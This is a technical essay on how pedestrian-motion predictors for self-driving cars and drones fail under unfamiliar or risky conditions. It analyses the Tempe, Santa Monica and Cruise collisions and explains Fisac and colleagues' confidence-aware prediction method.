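The networks' uncertainty scores hardly distinguished unfamiliar scenes from familiar ones. *Shifts* measured this with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar scene receives a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50%, and the predictors scored between 50.9% and 52.8%, so a planner could not have relied on their uncertainty to slow the car down in a new city. *Shifts* suggests that all the scenes may have been so unpredictable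 that unfamiliarity added little to the score.

Later methods did better. Tseng, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *3rd Place Solution for NeurIPS 2021 Shifts Challenge*, scored 8.64 in a competition using the dataset, compared with 10.57 for the best baseline in *Shifts*. Lower scores are better on this measure, which rewards both accurate forecasts and high uncertainty where forecasts are wrong. A separate detector for unfamiliar scenes, described by De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026) in *Forecasting the Past*, reached an AUROC of 71%.

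### Training on ordinary traffic and testing on risky traffic

Scenes from a new city are not necessarily more dangerous than those in the training data, so in *SafeShift*, Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2023) divided about 170,000 scenes from the Waymo dataset by risk. They scored each scene on features such as speed, braking and time to collision. They then recalculated the score as if a road user had carried on at the same speed, as a distracted driver might, to find scenes that stayed safe only because somebody reacted. They trained the predictors on the less risky scenes and kept the riskiest 20% for the test.

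MTR was then the leading predictor on the Waymo benchmark. On the risky scenes, its average error rose only from 0.72 to 0.74 metres and its final error stayed at 1.59 metres, but its collision rate rose from 0.044 to 0.100. The collision rate is the average number of other road users whose recorded tracks a forecast path runs into. It barely changed when the researchers divided the scenes at random, and it fell slightly in the unfamiliar group when they divided them by features such as lane shape and location.

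Displacement errors and collision rates can diverge partly because displacement errors count only the closest forecast path, while the collision rate also reflects the other paths. Some of the increase in the collision rate came from the scenes themselves, since the recorded tracks also overlapped more often in the risky group (0.017 compared with 0.005). After subtracting these overlaps, the collision rate still rises from 0.039 to 0.083.

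These collisions occur within the forecasts and don't involve a robot, but they can still mislead a planner. If a forecast shows a cyclist riding straight through a pedestrian, it omits the braking or swerving that actually took place, so the planner works from a wrong position for at least one of them. The figures average vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists together, so they don't show how much worse the pedestrian forecasts became.

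Stoler and colleagues also tried giving risky situations more weight in training and penalising predicted paths that collide with other road users. MTR's collision rate on the risky scenes fell from 0.100 to 0.086, but its average displacement error rose from 0.74 to 0.89 metres, so a developer who ranked predictors by that error would have rejected the change.

### Small changes to a person's observed movements

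Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues (2021), in *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?*, looked for the smallest changes to observed tracks that would make predictors forecast collisions between people. Slight changes were enough, which suggests that the predictors had learned less than intended about how people avoid each other.

In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) searched for changes to a car's past path that would make the forecast as wrong as possible. These changes increased the prediction error by more than 150% across three models and three datasets. In their case studies, a driver who followed such a path close to a self-driving car could cause it to make unsafe decisions.

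A large error in these tests may be partly due to how the tests measure error. After changing a car's past positions, researchers often still compare the forecast with the future recorded before the change. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) points out that the altered past might leave the car unable to make the turn it made in the recording. The test would then penalize the predictor for failing to forecast a physically impossible turn. The paper's method is designed to keep the future path feasible.

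These results describe the worst case. Ordinary tracking noise is random, so it will rarely match the most harmful change, and a pedestrian is unlikely to be trying to fool the robot. *TrajRS* (2026) addresses guarantees that would cover both deliberate changes and noise. It defines a predictor as robust if its error stays below a chosen limit whenever the observed positions change by no more than a given amount. Such a guarantee would cover a shaky track of a person walking normally, but not behavior absent from the predictor's training data.

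### People who are rare in the recordings

Children, wheelchair users, runners and people who suddenly turn back may make up so little of a dataset that errors in predicting their movements have little effect on the average error. None of the three main studies described above reports accuracy or calibration for any of these groups. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues report results by scene, Stoler and colleagues combine pedestrians with vehicles and cyclists, and *Shifts* covers only vehicles.

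Some indirect evidence suggests that forecasts may be worse for people who move unusually fast or slowly. Westny and colleagues compared several simple differences between datasets, such as size and number of road users, and found that the difference in average speed best predicted how well QCNet would transfer. But their datasets range from pedestrian squares to motorways, so this is weak evidence about forecasts for a running child.

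Missing inputs could be a problem even with plenty of recordings. Many predictors receive only positions and velocities, which may be the same for a child and an adult walking side by side. Suppose 2% of the people with a particular track are children, and 10% of the children but only 0.1% of the adults will dart into the road. A predictor that cannot tell them apart would be calibrated if it gave everyone about a 0.3% chance of darting out. A planner with a 1% risk threshold could ignore that possibility, even though the true chance for a child is 10%. An input such as height would help separate the two groups.

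Testing for these failures also takes a lot of data. If a predictor badly misjudged 5% of wheelchair users, a test with 50 wheelchair users would still have about an 8% chance of revealing no such failures.

### Systems that learn perception, prediction and planning together

The tests above don't evaluate the driving systems of 2025 and 2026 that use one network to turn sensor data into driving commands. If such a network produces no explicit forecast, displacement errors and calibration scores can't be computed. Some networks also output a forecast, which engineers can test in the usual way, but a good score doesn't guarantee that the network uses the forecast properly to produce commands.

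These networks also learn from a limited set of recordings, so the underlying cause of the problem remains. They may have an advantage because camera images can show that someone is small, running or using a wheelchair, which a predictor working only from positions cannot detect. A network can learn to use these details only if its training data includes enough examples in which they matter.

Nakamura and colleagues tested a small wheeled robot with a network that planned the robot's movements and predicted a pedestrian's together. The network learned from 10,000 simulated encounters and used the robot's goal and the direction of the person's movement as inputs. In one run, it wrongly predicted that the person would block the robot's goal. The robot drove straight ahead and collided with the person, who had also gone straight. In another run, the prediction was wrong but the robot reached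 its goal safely. This setup is much simpler than a driving system, but the runs show that combining planning and prediction does not by itself prevent prediction failures.

Testing these networks on recorded traffic can also hide failures, because the people in a recording do not react to what the robot does. Nakamura and colleagues warn that such tests can overestimate how much the robot influences pedestrians. For example, a network might have learned that pedestrians step back when a car edges forward. If a pedestrian kept walking, the mistake would become apparent only once the car was already moving.

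## Which real collisions were prediction failures

Tests on recordings and in simulation show that predictors can be wrong and overconfident, but not whether this has injured anyone. Investigators of a real collision usually find several faults, and a bad forecast may have made no difference to the outcome. Four questions help to identify the collisions in which it did:

1. Did the robot detect the person early enough to forecast their movement?
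2. Did the person do something the forecast treated as unlikely or impossible?
3. Was that behaviour more common than the forecast allowed?
4. Would a better forecast have given the robot time to avoid the person?

If the robot never detected the person, the failure was in sensing. If the forecast was right and the robot hit the person anyway, the planner or the brakes failed. Overconfidence is the hardest to establish, because one collision is little evidence of how often people behave as that person did. An investigator needs data on that frequency, or evidence that the software's design left the behaviour out.

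Whether there was time depends on the stopping distance. A vehicle moving at speed $v$, with a delay $t_d$ before it starts braking and a deceleration $a$, needs about

$$d = v\,t_d + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Once the person is closer than that, a correct forecast can make the collision less severe, but the vehicle can no longer stop in time. A collision that passes all four parts of the test may still have other causes, and correcting any one of them might have prevented it.

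### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving division killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The modified Volvo SUV was driving itself at about 45 mph in the right-hand lane, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published a detailed timeline in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

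The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead, and the software tracked her until the collision, so detection did not fail. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
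| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travels along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between staying still and travelling along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travels along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the woman's earlier positions. A single position gives no direction of travel, so until the software had tracked her for longer under the new label, it usually forecast that she would stay still. It also based forecasts on what each type of object typically does, and it predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would follow that lane. It therefore forecast that she would stand still or move with the traffic, but never that she would walk across the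 road.

A much simpler predictor might have done better. Based on the lane widths the NTSB gives, the pedestrian covered roughly nine metres between detection and impact, which works out to a brisk walking pace. If she walked steadily, extending her movement in a straight line would have predicted that she would enter the car's path.

The software could make such a forecast for someone it had continuously classified as a pedestrian. Away from crosswalks, though, it gave pedestrians no explicit goal, such as reaching the other side. According to the NTSB, the software failed to classify her as a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk and the design did not allow for jaywalking. This deployed vehicle therefore had the missing-goal problem, and the classification error made it worse.

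Uber's vehicle operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks during tests. A later count found 66 pedestrians in one day on about 150 metres of the same road, which has no pavement. An event at a nearby business probably raised the number.

The NTSB's timeline lists forecasts without probabilities, so it does not show what probability the software assigned to a crossing. But the car drove as if the chance were negligible. It began to slow slightly in the last few seconds only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

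The changing classifications were evidence that the software had not identified what it was tracking. A careful design would widen the forecast in response. Uber's software instead made its narrowest forecast when it had the least information, because it assumed that an unknown object would stay exactly where it was. It treated such an object as a possible obstacle only if the object was directly in the car's path.

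This directly affected the car's plan. At 1.5 seconds before impact, when the woman was partly in the car's lane, the software planned to steer around her to the right. She was walking from left to right, so the path would be clear only if she stood still. Within 0.3 seconds, she had moved far enough to make that path unusable.

#### Whether a better forecast would have left time

Uber limited the car's automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second cubed. By a rough calculation, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph under these limits. It was that far away about 2.2 seconds before it hit the pedestrian. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the software predicted that a bicycle would continue along the left lane. A correct forecast then would have come early enough for the car to stop.

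The software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, with about 22 metres left. It then suppressed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do whenever avoiding a collision would require exceeding its braking limits. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the operator received no alert when it began. Uber had added the pause because the system sometimes detected hazards that did not exist, and braking hard for each one would have been dangerous.

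After the pause, the software calculated that it still could not avoid the collision within its braking limits. It was not designed to brake as hard as possible just to reduce the force of an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Removing the pause alone would not have helped much. If the car had braked 1.2 seconds before impact but kept to Uber's braking limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph, mainly because the deceleration would have built up slowly. Tempe police estimated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. At that rate it needed about 21 metres to stop, so immediate full braking might have narrowly avoided her or at least made the impact much slower.

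These braking faults were separate from the prediction faults, but they would not have mattered if the system had correctly predicted the crossing earlier. The pause applied only to emergencies, and a crossing predicted more than about 2.2 seconds ahead would not have been an emergency.

#### The other causes

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. She had been looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash while her phone streamed a television show. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the impact. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. It also found that the company had not adequately managed the risk from the software's inability to classify the pedestrian and predict her path.

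Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The braking would have started only 1.4 seconds before the original impact, but in those 17 cases it slowed the car enough for her to walk out of the way. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates how well the system would have done at night.

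Uber ran its own simulation of the crash with software from September 2018. This version identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross and braked in time. Unlike the earlier software, it kept a person's previous positions when their classification changed and included crossing outside a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals. Because Uber changed prediction, classification and braking together, the simulation cannot show how much each change contributed.

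The Tempe collision meets all four parts of the test, though the software's stated probabilities are not public. It was a prediction failure, but also a failure of classification, braking design and human supervision.

### The child struck in Santa Monica

A more recent collision is harder to classify. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV ahead. The Waymo car braked from 17 mph but hit her near its right headlight. She reported minor injuries.

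Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. It also says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

If the car decelerated at 8 metres per second squared, slowing from 17 to 6 mph took about 0.6 seconds and three metres. Even a perfect forecast made as soon as she appeared could hardly have helped, because the car was already braking hard. So by Waymo's account, the collision was not a failure to predict the movement of someone the car could see.

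At the same deceleration, a driver who starts braking about a quarter of a second earlier would hit the pedestrian at 6 mph instead of 14 mph. Waymo's comparison with a human driver therefore concerns reaction time. It puts both drivers in the same situation, so it does not show whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly beside a line of vehicles outside a school.

Waymo does not name the model in its post, but it may be the one in Trent Victor's slides on the company's safety research. That model represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict, and it is fitted to data on how quickly people respond.

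A slightly lower speed could have mattered a great deal. For a given deceleration $a$ and braking distance $d$, the speed at contact is

$$v_{\text{contact}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2ad}$$

If Waymo's figures are exactly 17 and 6 mph, a car that started braking from $\sqrt{17^2 - 6^2}$, or about 15.9 mph, would have stopped just as it reached her, assuming she came into view at the same distance and the car braked equally hard. The point of contact also suggests that she had crossed most of the car's width, so she might have got clear if the car had arrived a moment later.

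A school zone with a 15 mph limit ended about 40 feet (12 metres) before the point of impact, where the limit was 25 mph. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably speeding moments earlier. That is possible, but the published figures do not establish it. The car had recently turned left from a stop sign, and a gentle acceleration of less than 1 metre per second squared would have taken it from 15 to 17 mph after it left the zone.

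#### The state of the investigations

When the NTSB released its findings on 3 March 2026, it gave no probable cause and was still investigating all aspects of the collision. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, had opened a separate preliminary evaluation on 28 January. According to the opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the purpose is to find out whether the car used "appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. The evaluation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles.

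A Reuters report carried later in 2026 by The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, is mainly about a separate inquiry. It mentions the Santa Monica investigation but gives no outcome.

The most useful evidence here would be video of the collision synchronised with the car's planned paths and the predicted trajectories of other road users, along with an explanation of the software's decisions. NHTSA has requested all of this, but the answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. Nobody outside the investigations can yet check what the car predicted, or whether it made any prediction for people who might be hidden by the queue.

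### Whether a forecast can be overconfident about hidden people

Most of the predictors discussed so far forecast the movements of people the robot has already detected. A planner that relies only on them includes no risk from anyone else. Its calculation leaves out a term:

$$P_{\text{collision}} \approx P_{\text{visible}} + P_{\text{hidden}}$$

where $P_{\text{hidden}}$ is the risk of hitting someone who emerges from an area the sensors cannot see, and both risks are small. Leaving out this term is the same as setting it to zero. Children do sometimes run out from between vehicles near schools, so zero is too low. In this sense, driving quickly past a hidden area can reflect an overconfident forecast, even though the software never forecast anything about the child who appeared.

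A planner needs some assumption about hidden areas before it can treat a path as safe, whether engineers write it as a probability or build it into a speed limit. If the assumption is that nobody will come out, it can be wrong in the same way as any other forecast. One objection is that this stretches the word "forecast" too far, because software that has not detected anybody has no track to extend and no probability to get wrong, and choosing a speed near parked cars could be treated simply as a driving rule. But that rule would still depend on an assumption about whether someone will come out.

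A stronger objection is that the software may have estimated the risk correctly but been set to tolerate it. Suppose a child runs into the path of one car in every 1,000 that pass a queue like this one. A planner that used this probability and a 1% collision threshold would drive past without slowing down. Its forecast would be calibrated, and the fault would lie in the threshold, which is far too lenient for a fleet that passes schools every day.

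We can't tell from the car's speed which of these happened in Santa Monica. It was going 17 mph, well below the 25 mph limit. The software might have been allowing for hidden children, but the car might equally have still been speeding up after its turn. Records of the car's planned speed for the rest of the street would help distinguish the two.

To find out whether the forecast was overconfident, investigators would also need to know how often children emerge in front of cars in similar conditions. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had driven through a school zone, which could provide part of the denominator for that rate. It also asked how the cars detect and classify children and groups of children, which matters because seeing several children on the pavement is a good reason to expect another one behind a vehicle.

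A car that allows for every person who might be hidden has to drive slowly past parked vehicles. With a delay of 0.2 seconds before braking and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, a car needs about 10 metres to stop from 25 mph, 5 metres from 17 mph and 2 metres from 10 mph. Driving past 100 metres of parked cars takes about 9 seconds at 25 mph and 22 seconds at 10 mph. The slower speed seems reasonable outside a school at drop-off time, but a car that slowed this much for every parked vehicle in a city would constantly hold up traffic. A useful forecast of hidden people therefore has to depend on the place and the time of day.

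The available evidence does not establish that the Santa Monica collision was a prediction failure. It may turn out to be one if the car's software ignored hidden pedestrians or badly underestimated how likely they were to appear.

### The Cruise collision and the limits of crash counts

A different kind of mistake led a driverless car to seriously injure a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but hit her. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled the software the following month to change how it responded after a collision.

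The car dragged the pedestrian because its software had incorrectly identified what had just happened and where she was. A better prediction of where she would walk would not have corrected that error. It is still fair to ask whether the car could have predicted that the first collision would throw her into its lane.

Crash totals do not distinguish between these kinds of failure. According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in 2026 by early October. The company put more cars on the road over this period, so the increase alone does not show that each car became less safe. In 82 of the 186 crashes in 2026, the Waymo car was stationary, and more than 80% of them caused no apparent injuries.

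A pedestrian's death in a crash may not be evidence of a prediction failure. The Los Angeles Times also reports that a Waymo car was one of the vehicles involved in a crash that killed a pedestrian in Dallas in August 2026, but did not appear to be at fault. Counting prediction failures would require the forecasts made before each crash, as in the Tempe timeline. Without them, neither a rising total nor a low injury rate shows how often overconfident forecasts cause collisions.

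### Injuries to bystanders from drones

An outdoor drone injury is relevant here only if the drone was forecasting people's movements and using those forecasts to choose its path. In 2015, a toddler in Stourport-on-Severn, England, lost an eye after a family friend lost control of the drone he was flying. The friend was steering, so the injury was not caused by an automatic planner acting on a bad forecast.

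In December 2024, several drones fell during a light show in Orlando, Florida, and one seriously injured a seven-year-old boy. Drones in such shows follow programmed routes and do not plan around forecasts of where spectators will walk. A falling drone cannot follow a new path anyway.

Neither case is evidence of overconfident pedestrian prediction. An investigator would need records showing that an autonomous drone had detected the person, forecast their path and still had enough control to avoid them. The best-known drone evidence comes from laboratory experiments, including those in which Fisac and colleagues flew a quadcopter around walking people.

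## Inferring from a person's steps how far to trust the model

Fisac and colleagues designed their quadcopter's software to widen its forecast when a person no longer moves as the model predicts. After each step, the software checks how probable that step was under the model and adjusts a single number, called model confidence or beta ($\beta$). A high beta gives a narrow forecast, and a low beta gives a wide one that usually makes the planner keep further away from the person. The software doesn't have to work out why the person moved unexpectedly.

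The robot estimates one number, how far to trust its model of the person, because this takes much less evidence than relearning the model during the flight. It observes very little of any one person's walking, so a relearned model could easily overfit by copying accidental details of a few steps.

### The Boltzmann formula

The predictor gives every action $u$ that a person could take from position $x$ a value $Q$. For the quadcopter, an action is a step and the value depends on the goal $g$:

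$$Q(x,u;g) = -\lVert u\rVert - \lVert x+u-g\rVert$$

This is the length of the step plus the remaining distance to the goal, with a minus sign so that shorter routes score higher. If the goal is far away, a step of length $\ell$ at an angle $\varphi$ to the direct line scores about $\ell(1-\cos\varphi)$ less than a direct step. A one-metre step therefore scores about 0.3 lower at 45 degrees and about 1 lower at 90 degrees.

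The Boltzmann formula turns these values into probabilities:

$$P(u \mid x;\beta,g) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u;g)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(x,u';g)}}$$

When beta is zero, all actions are equally likely. As beta grows, the probability of the best action approaches one. The probabilities depend only on the product of beta and $Q$, so a beta of 10 means little unless we know the units of distance and the length of a step.

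### Confidence in the model instead of the person's rationality

Cognitive scientists use the same formula to describe people who usually, but not always, choose the best option. They call beta the rationality coefficient, and a low value means the person acts almost at random.

Fisac and colleagues kept the formula but used beta to measure how far the robot should trust its model of the person. Someone who walks around a coffee spill is behaving sensibly, but their steps look irrational to a robot that has not detected the spill. On her website, Sylvia Herbert, a co-author of the quadcopter study, gives another example, a bee flying into the room. In both cases, beta is low because the model is missing something. Beta can change within a second, as soon as the person is past the spill, so the software has to keep estimating it.

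This also helps when the person's true goal is missing from the list. If the person's steps suit none of the listed goals, adding beta lets the predictor account for them by inferring that its model is currently poor.

### Updating beta and forgetting old evidence

The software stores a probability for each of about ten values of beta, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. Roboticists call this set of probabilities a belief, written $b(\beta)$. After observing a step $u^t$ from position $x^t$, the software updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

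$$b^{t+1}(\beta) = \frac{P(u^t \mid x^t;\beta,g)\,b^t(\beta)}{\sum_{\beta'} P(u^t \mid x^t;\beta',g)\,b^t(\beta')}$$

If the goal is also unknown, the software stores a probability for every combination of beta and goal. It estimates some other quantities separately because including them in these combinations would be impractical. For example, it keeps a running average of the person's walking speed and uses the latest figure in each update. A fall in beta can also indicate when such estimates need revising.

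Between observations, the software moves the probabilities slightly back towards being equal, which gradually reduces the influence of old steps. Fisac and colleagues describe this only in words. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, give an explicit formula for a later version of the method, which uses beta to scale the spread of a neural predictor's forecasts:

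$$b_-^{t}(\beta) = (1-\epsilon)\,b_+^{t-1}(\beta) + \epsilon\, b^0(\beta)$$

Here $b_+^{t-1}$ is the belief after the last observation, $b^0$ is the starting belief, and $b_-^t$ is the belief used in the next update. The constant $\epsilon$ sets how quickly past observations lose influence.

### A worked example of the update

The numbers in this example are invented. A person can take a direct step, a diagonal step or a sidestep. Their values are 0, −0.3 and −1, which roughly match the one-metre steps described above. Beta is either 10 or 0.05, and the software initially assigns each a probability of 50%.

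| Action | Value | Probability if beta is 10 | Probability if beta is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct step | 0 | 95.3% | 34.1% |
| Diagonal step | −0.3 | 4.7% | 33.5% |
| Sidestep | −1 | 0.004% | 32.4% |

If the person sidesteps, the belief that beta is 10 falls from 50% to about 0.013%, because a sidestep is about 7,500 times more likely under the low value of beta. A diagonal step would reduce that belief only to about 12%.

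The belief recovers much more slowly because a direct step is only 2.8 times more likely under the high value. Without forgetting, it takes nine direct steps after the sidestep to bring the belief back above 50%.

Without forgetting, a long run of normal steps can also delay the response to unexpected ones. If the person takes 20 direct steps from the start, the odds in favour of the high value are more than 800 million to one. A single sidestep leaves the belief in that value above 99.99%, and it takes three in a row to bring it below 50%.

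Now suppose the software forgets at a rate of $\epsilon = 0.05$. The belief levels off at about 98.5%, however many direct steps the person takes. One sidestep then cuts it to 0.3%, and four direct steps bring it back above 50%. So forgetting speeds up both the response to a sidestep and the recovery afterward.

At a belief of 98.5%, the software assigns a probability of about 0.5% to a further sidestep. After it observes one, the probability of another rises to about 32%.

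These effects are so sharp partly because each step is a metre long. If the software observed the person every 0.1 metres, the three values would be 0, −0.03 and −0.1, and one sideways movement would only reduce the belief from 50% to 34%. Ten such movements in a row, which add up to one metre, would reduce it to about 0.16%.

### How the forecast widens, and where it can still be wrong

The software makes a separate forecast for each value of beta and averages the results, weighted by the belief. When the low values gain weight, the probability spreads over more of the room.

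But someone can walk to an unlisted place without lowering the estimate of beta much. Suppose a person walks steadily at 30 degrees to the line towards a distant listed goal, the model allows one-metre steps in any direction, and beta is again either 10 or 0.05. With a beta of 10, headings vary around the goal direction by about 18 degrees, which makes a heading of 30 degrees about twice as likely as it is with a beta of 0.05. Each step therefore increases the belief in the high value, from 50% to about 97% after five steps, even though the model has the wrong goal. Any steady deviation of less than about 37 degrees also increases this belief.

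A longer list of values, like the one Fisac and colleagues used, reduces this problem. The belief would settle near a beta of 4, which gives the forecast for two steps ahead a sideways standard deviation of about 0.66 metres, compared with 0.44 metres for a beta of 10. The forecast is still centred on the wrong line, but it no longer practically rules out the person's true position, which would be one metre to the side by then.

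A very low beta causes a different problem. The simulated person turns in a random direction at every step and so doesn't get far. Someone who walks at one metre per second and changes direction at random every quarter of a second will typically be only about 0.7 metres from the start after two seconds. A real person walking steadily to an unlisted place would have covered two metres. The forecast covers every direction, but it gives little probability to the distance a purposeful walker covers.

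### Joining the forecast to a planner with FaSTrack

A planner also has to allow for the robot's own errors. The quadcopter's planner treats it as a point that can change velocity instantly, but a real quadcopter has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways, and air currents can push it off course.

FaSTrack, a framework that Herbert, Chen and colleagues published in 2017, calculates in advance how far the robot could stray from its planned path. Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues (2018), in *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance*, explain that it treats path-following as a pursuit game in which the planned position moves in whatever way is hardest to follow, the wind blows in the worst direction up to an assumed limit, and the robot tries to stay close. Solving the game gives a tracking error bound, which is the region around the planned position that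 the robot never leaves, and a controller that keeps the robot inside it. During flight, the controller only looks up commands in a table.

The quadcopter's bound is a box. Fisac and colleagues define a collision as the quadcopter entering a square 0.3 metres across, centred on the person. If the box were 0.2 metres wide, the planner would have to sum the forecast's probability over a square 0.5 metres across. That square has nearly three times the area, so the computed risk would nearly triple if the probability were spread roughly evenly there.

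When the total at a point exceeds 1%, the planner rejects that point and every path that continues from it. As beta falls and the forecast spreads, some points near the expected route become acceptable and some further away become unacceptable. The quadcopter then waits or takes a different path.

In this safety calculation, the tracking bound holds for any wind up to the assumed limit, but the collision probability can be no more accurate than the forecast of the pedestrian's motion.

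The planner also judges a path only by its riskiest single moment, which Fisac and colleagues say errs on the side of optimism. They reject treating the moments as independent, which they call unrealistic and too cautious, because a person's positions at successive moments are closely related. For a path with 20 moments at 0.8% risk each, the planner's method gives a total risk of 0.8%, while assuming independence gives about 15%. The true risk would normally be somewhere in between.

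### The experiment with 48 recorded walks

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people with a motion-capture system, which measured each person's position about 235 times a second. They then replayed the walks while a simulated quadcopter flew to a set position in the same space. There were 16 walks in each of three situations:

- The person walked straight to a goal that the robot knew.
- The person walked to a known goal but had to go around a coffee spill that the robot did not know about.
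- The person walked in a triangle, first to two known goals and then back to the start, which was not on the robot's list.

For each walk, the researchers ran the simulation with beta fixed at 0.05, with beta fixed at 10, and with beta inferred from the person's steps. They measured safety by the smallest horizontal distance between the person and the quadcopter, and efficiency by the flight time.

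| Situation | Smallest distance with inferred beta | Flight time with inferred beta |
|---|---|---|
| Known goal | Similar to both fixed values | Similar to both fixed values |
| Unknown spill | Larger than with either fixed value | Shorter than with either fixed value |
| Unlisted goal | Similar to both fixed values | Several seconds shorter than with either fixed value |

The first situation tested whether inferring beta does any harm when the model is right. The software's predictions started out uncertain and became more confident as the person walked directly to the goal. The low fixed value did not make the quadcopter slower here, although the researchers had expected it to.

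Inferring beta had the clearest benefit in the spill scenario, where it almost always kept the quadcopter at a safe distance. In one example from Fisac and colleagues, the quadcopter with a beta of 10 kept to its course and came dangerously close to the person, the one with a beta of 0.05 made a large detour, and the one with inferred beta made a slight one.

Across all the walks around the spill, however, the quadcopter with a beta of 0.05 also came closer to people than the one with inferred beta. That is surprising if a low beta simply means more caution. The wandering described above may explain it. A forecast in which people wander near their current position could make a path look safe even though someone is about to walk across it.

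With the unlisted goal, inferring beta saved time but did not increase the distance. Fisac and colleagues conclude that this inference makes flights safer and more efficient when the model is missing an obstacle or a goal. Their distance measurements support the safety claim only for the missing obstacle.

#### How far the results go

Fisac and colleagues chose the fixed values of 0.05 and 10, which are at opposite ends of a range, to show typical failures. The experiment does not include a moderate fixed value, such as 1, so it shows that inferring beta can be better than fixing it at a very bad value, but not that it is better than fixing it at a reasonable one.

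Forty-eight flights are also too few to confirm a collision risk as low as 1%. If the true risk were 3% per flight, there would still be about a 23% chance of completing all 48 without a collision.

Because the walks were recordings, nobody could step aside or stop to look at the quadcopter. This matches the predictor's assumption that people do not react to the robot. Fisac and colleagues argue that the assumption is plausible for small drones that are meant to stay out of people's way, and that people who do avoid the robot would only make a collision less likely. Avoidance usually does make a collision less likely, but a person and a robot could both move to the same side, as two people meeting in a corridor sometimes do.

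The researchers also flew a real Crazyflie 2.0, a small research quadcopter, around a walking person. This separate demonstration did not produce comparable measurements, but it shows that the software can run fast enough to control a real aircraft.

The conditions were favourable in other ways. Motion capture gave the software far more accurate positions than a robot's own sensors would on a street, and Fisac and colleagues note that a more realistic system would need something like lidar. They also wrote the model of the person by hand, giving it a short list of goals and a preference for direct routes, so the results do not show how well the method would work with a trained neural predictor.

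### The journal version and several people at once

Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues give a longer account in a 2020 robotics journal article, *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*. They analyse the safety of the combined method by relating it to reachability analysis, which calculates all the positions a person could occupy. They describe the resulting paths as collision-free "to a good approximation" with a probability that the user chooses. They also demonstrate the method with a small quadcopter and a pedestrian.

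Both versions deal with one robot and one person. Forecasting several people together quickly becomes too slow. Bajcsy (2019), in a talk also called *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, gave an example in which each person or robot can be in 1,000 positions, so two of them have a million combinations and four have a trillion.

The extension by Bajcsy and colleagues, called SCAFFOLD, avoids this by forecasting each person separately and ignoring how people affect each other. It combines the risks as if they were independent:

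$$P_{\text{any}} \approx 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\left(1 - P_i\right)$$

where $P_i$ is the probability of colliding with person $i$. If two people each pose a risk of 0.6%, the total is about 1.2%, and a planner with a 1% threshold rejects the path.

People affect each other, so these forecasts are sometimes wrong. The researchers rely on beta to make up for this. They expect that when two people steer around each other, their steps will fit the model badly, beta will fall and the forecasts will widen. The robots avoid each other by planning in a fixed order of priority, and each treats the paths of those before it as moving obstacles.

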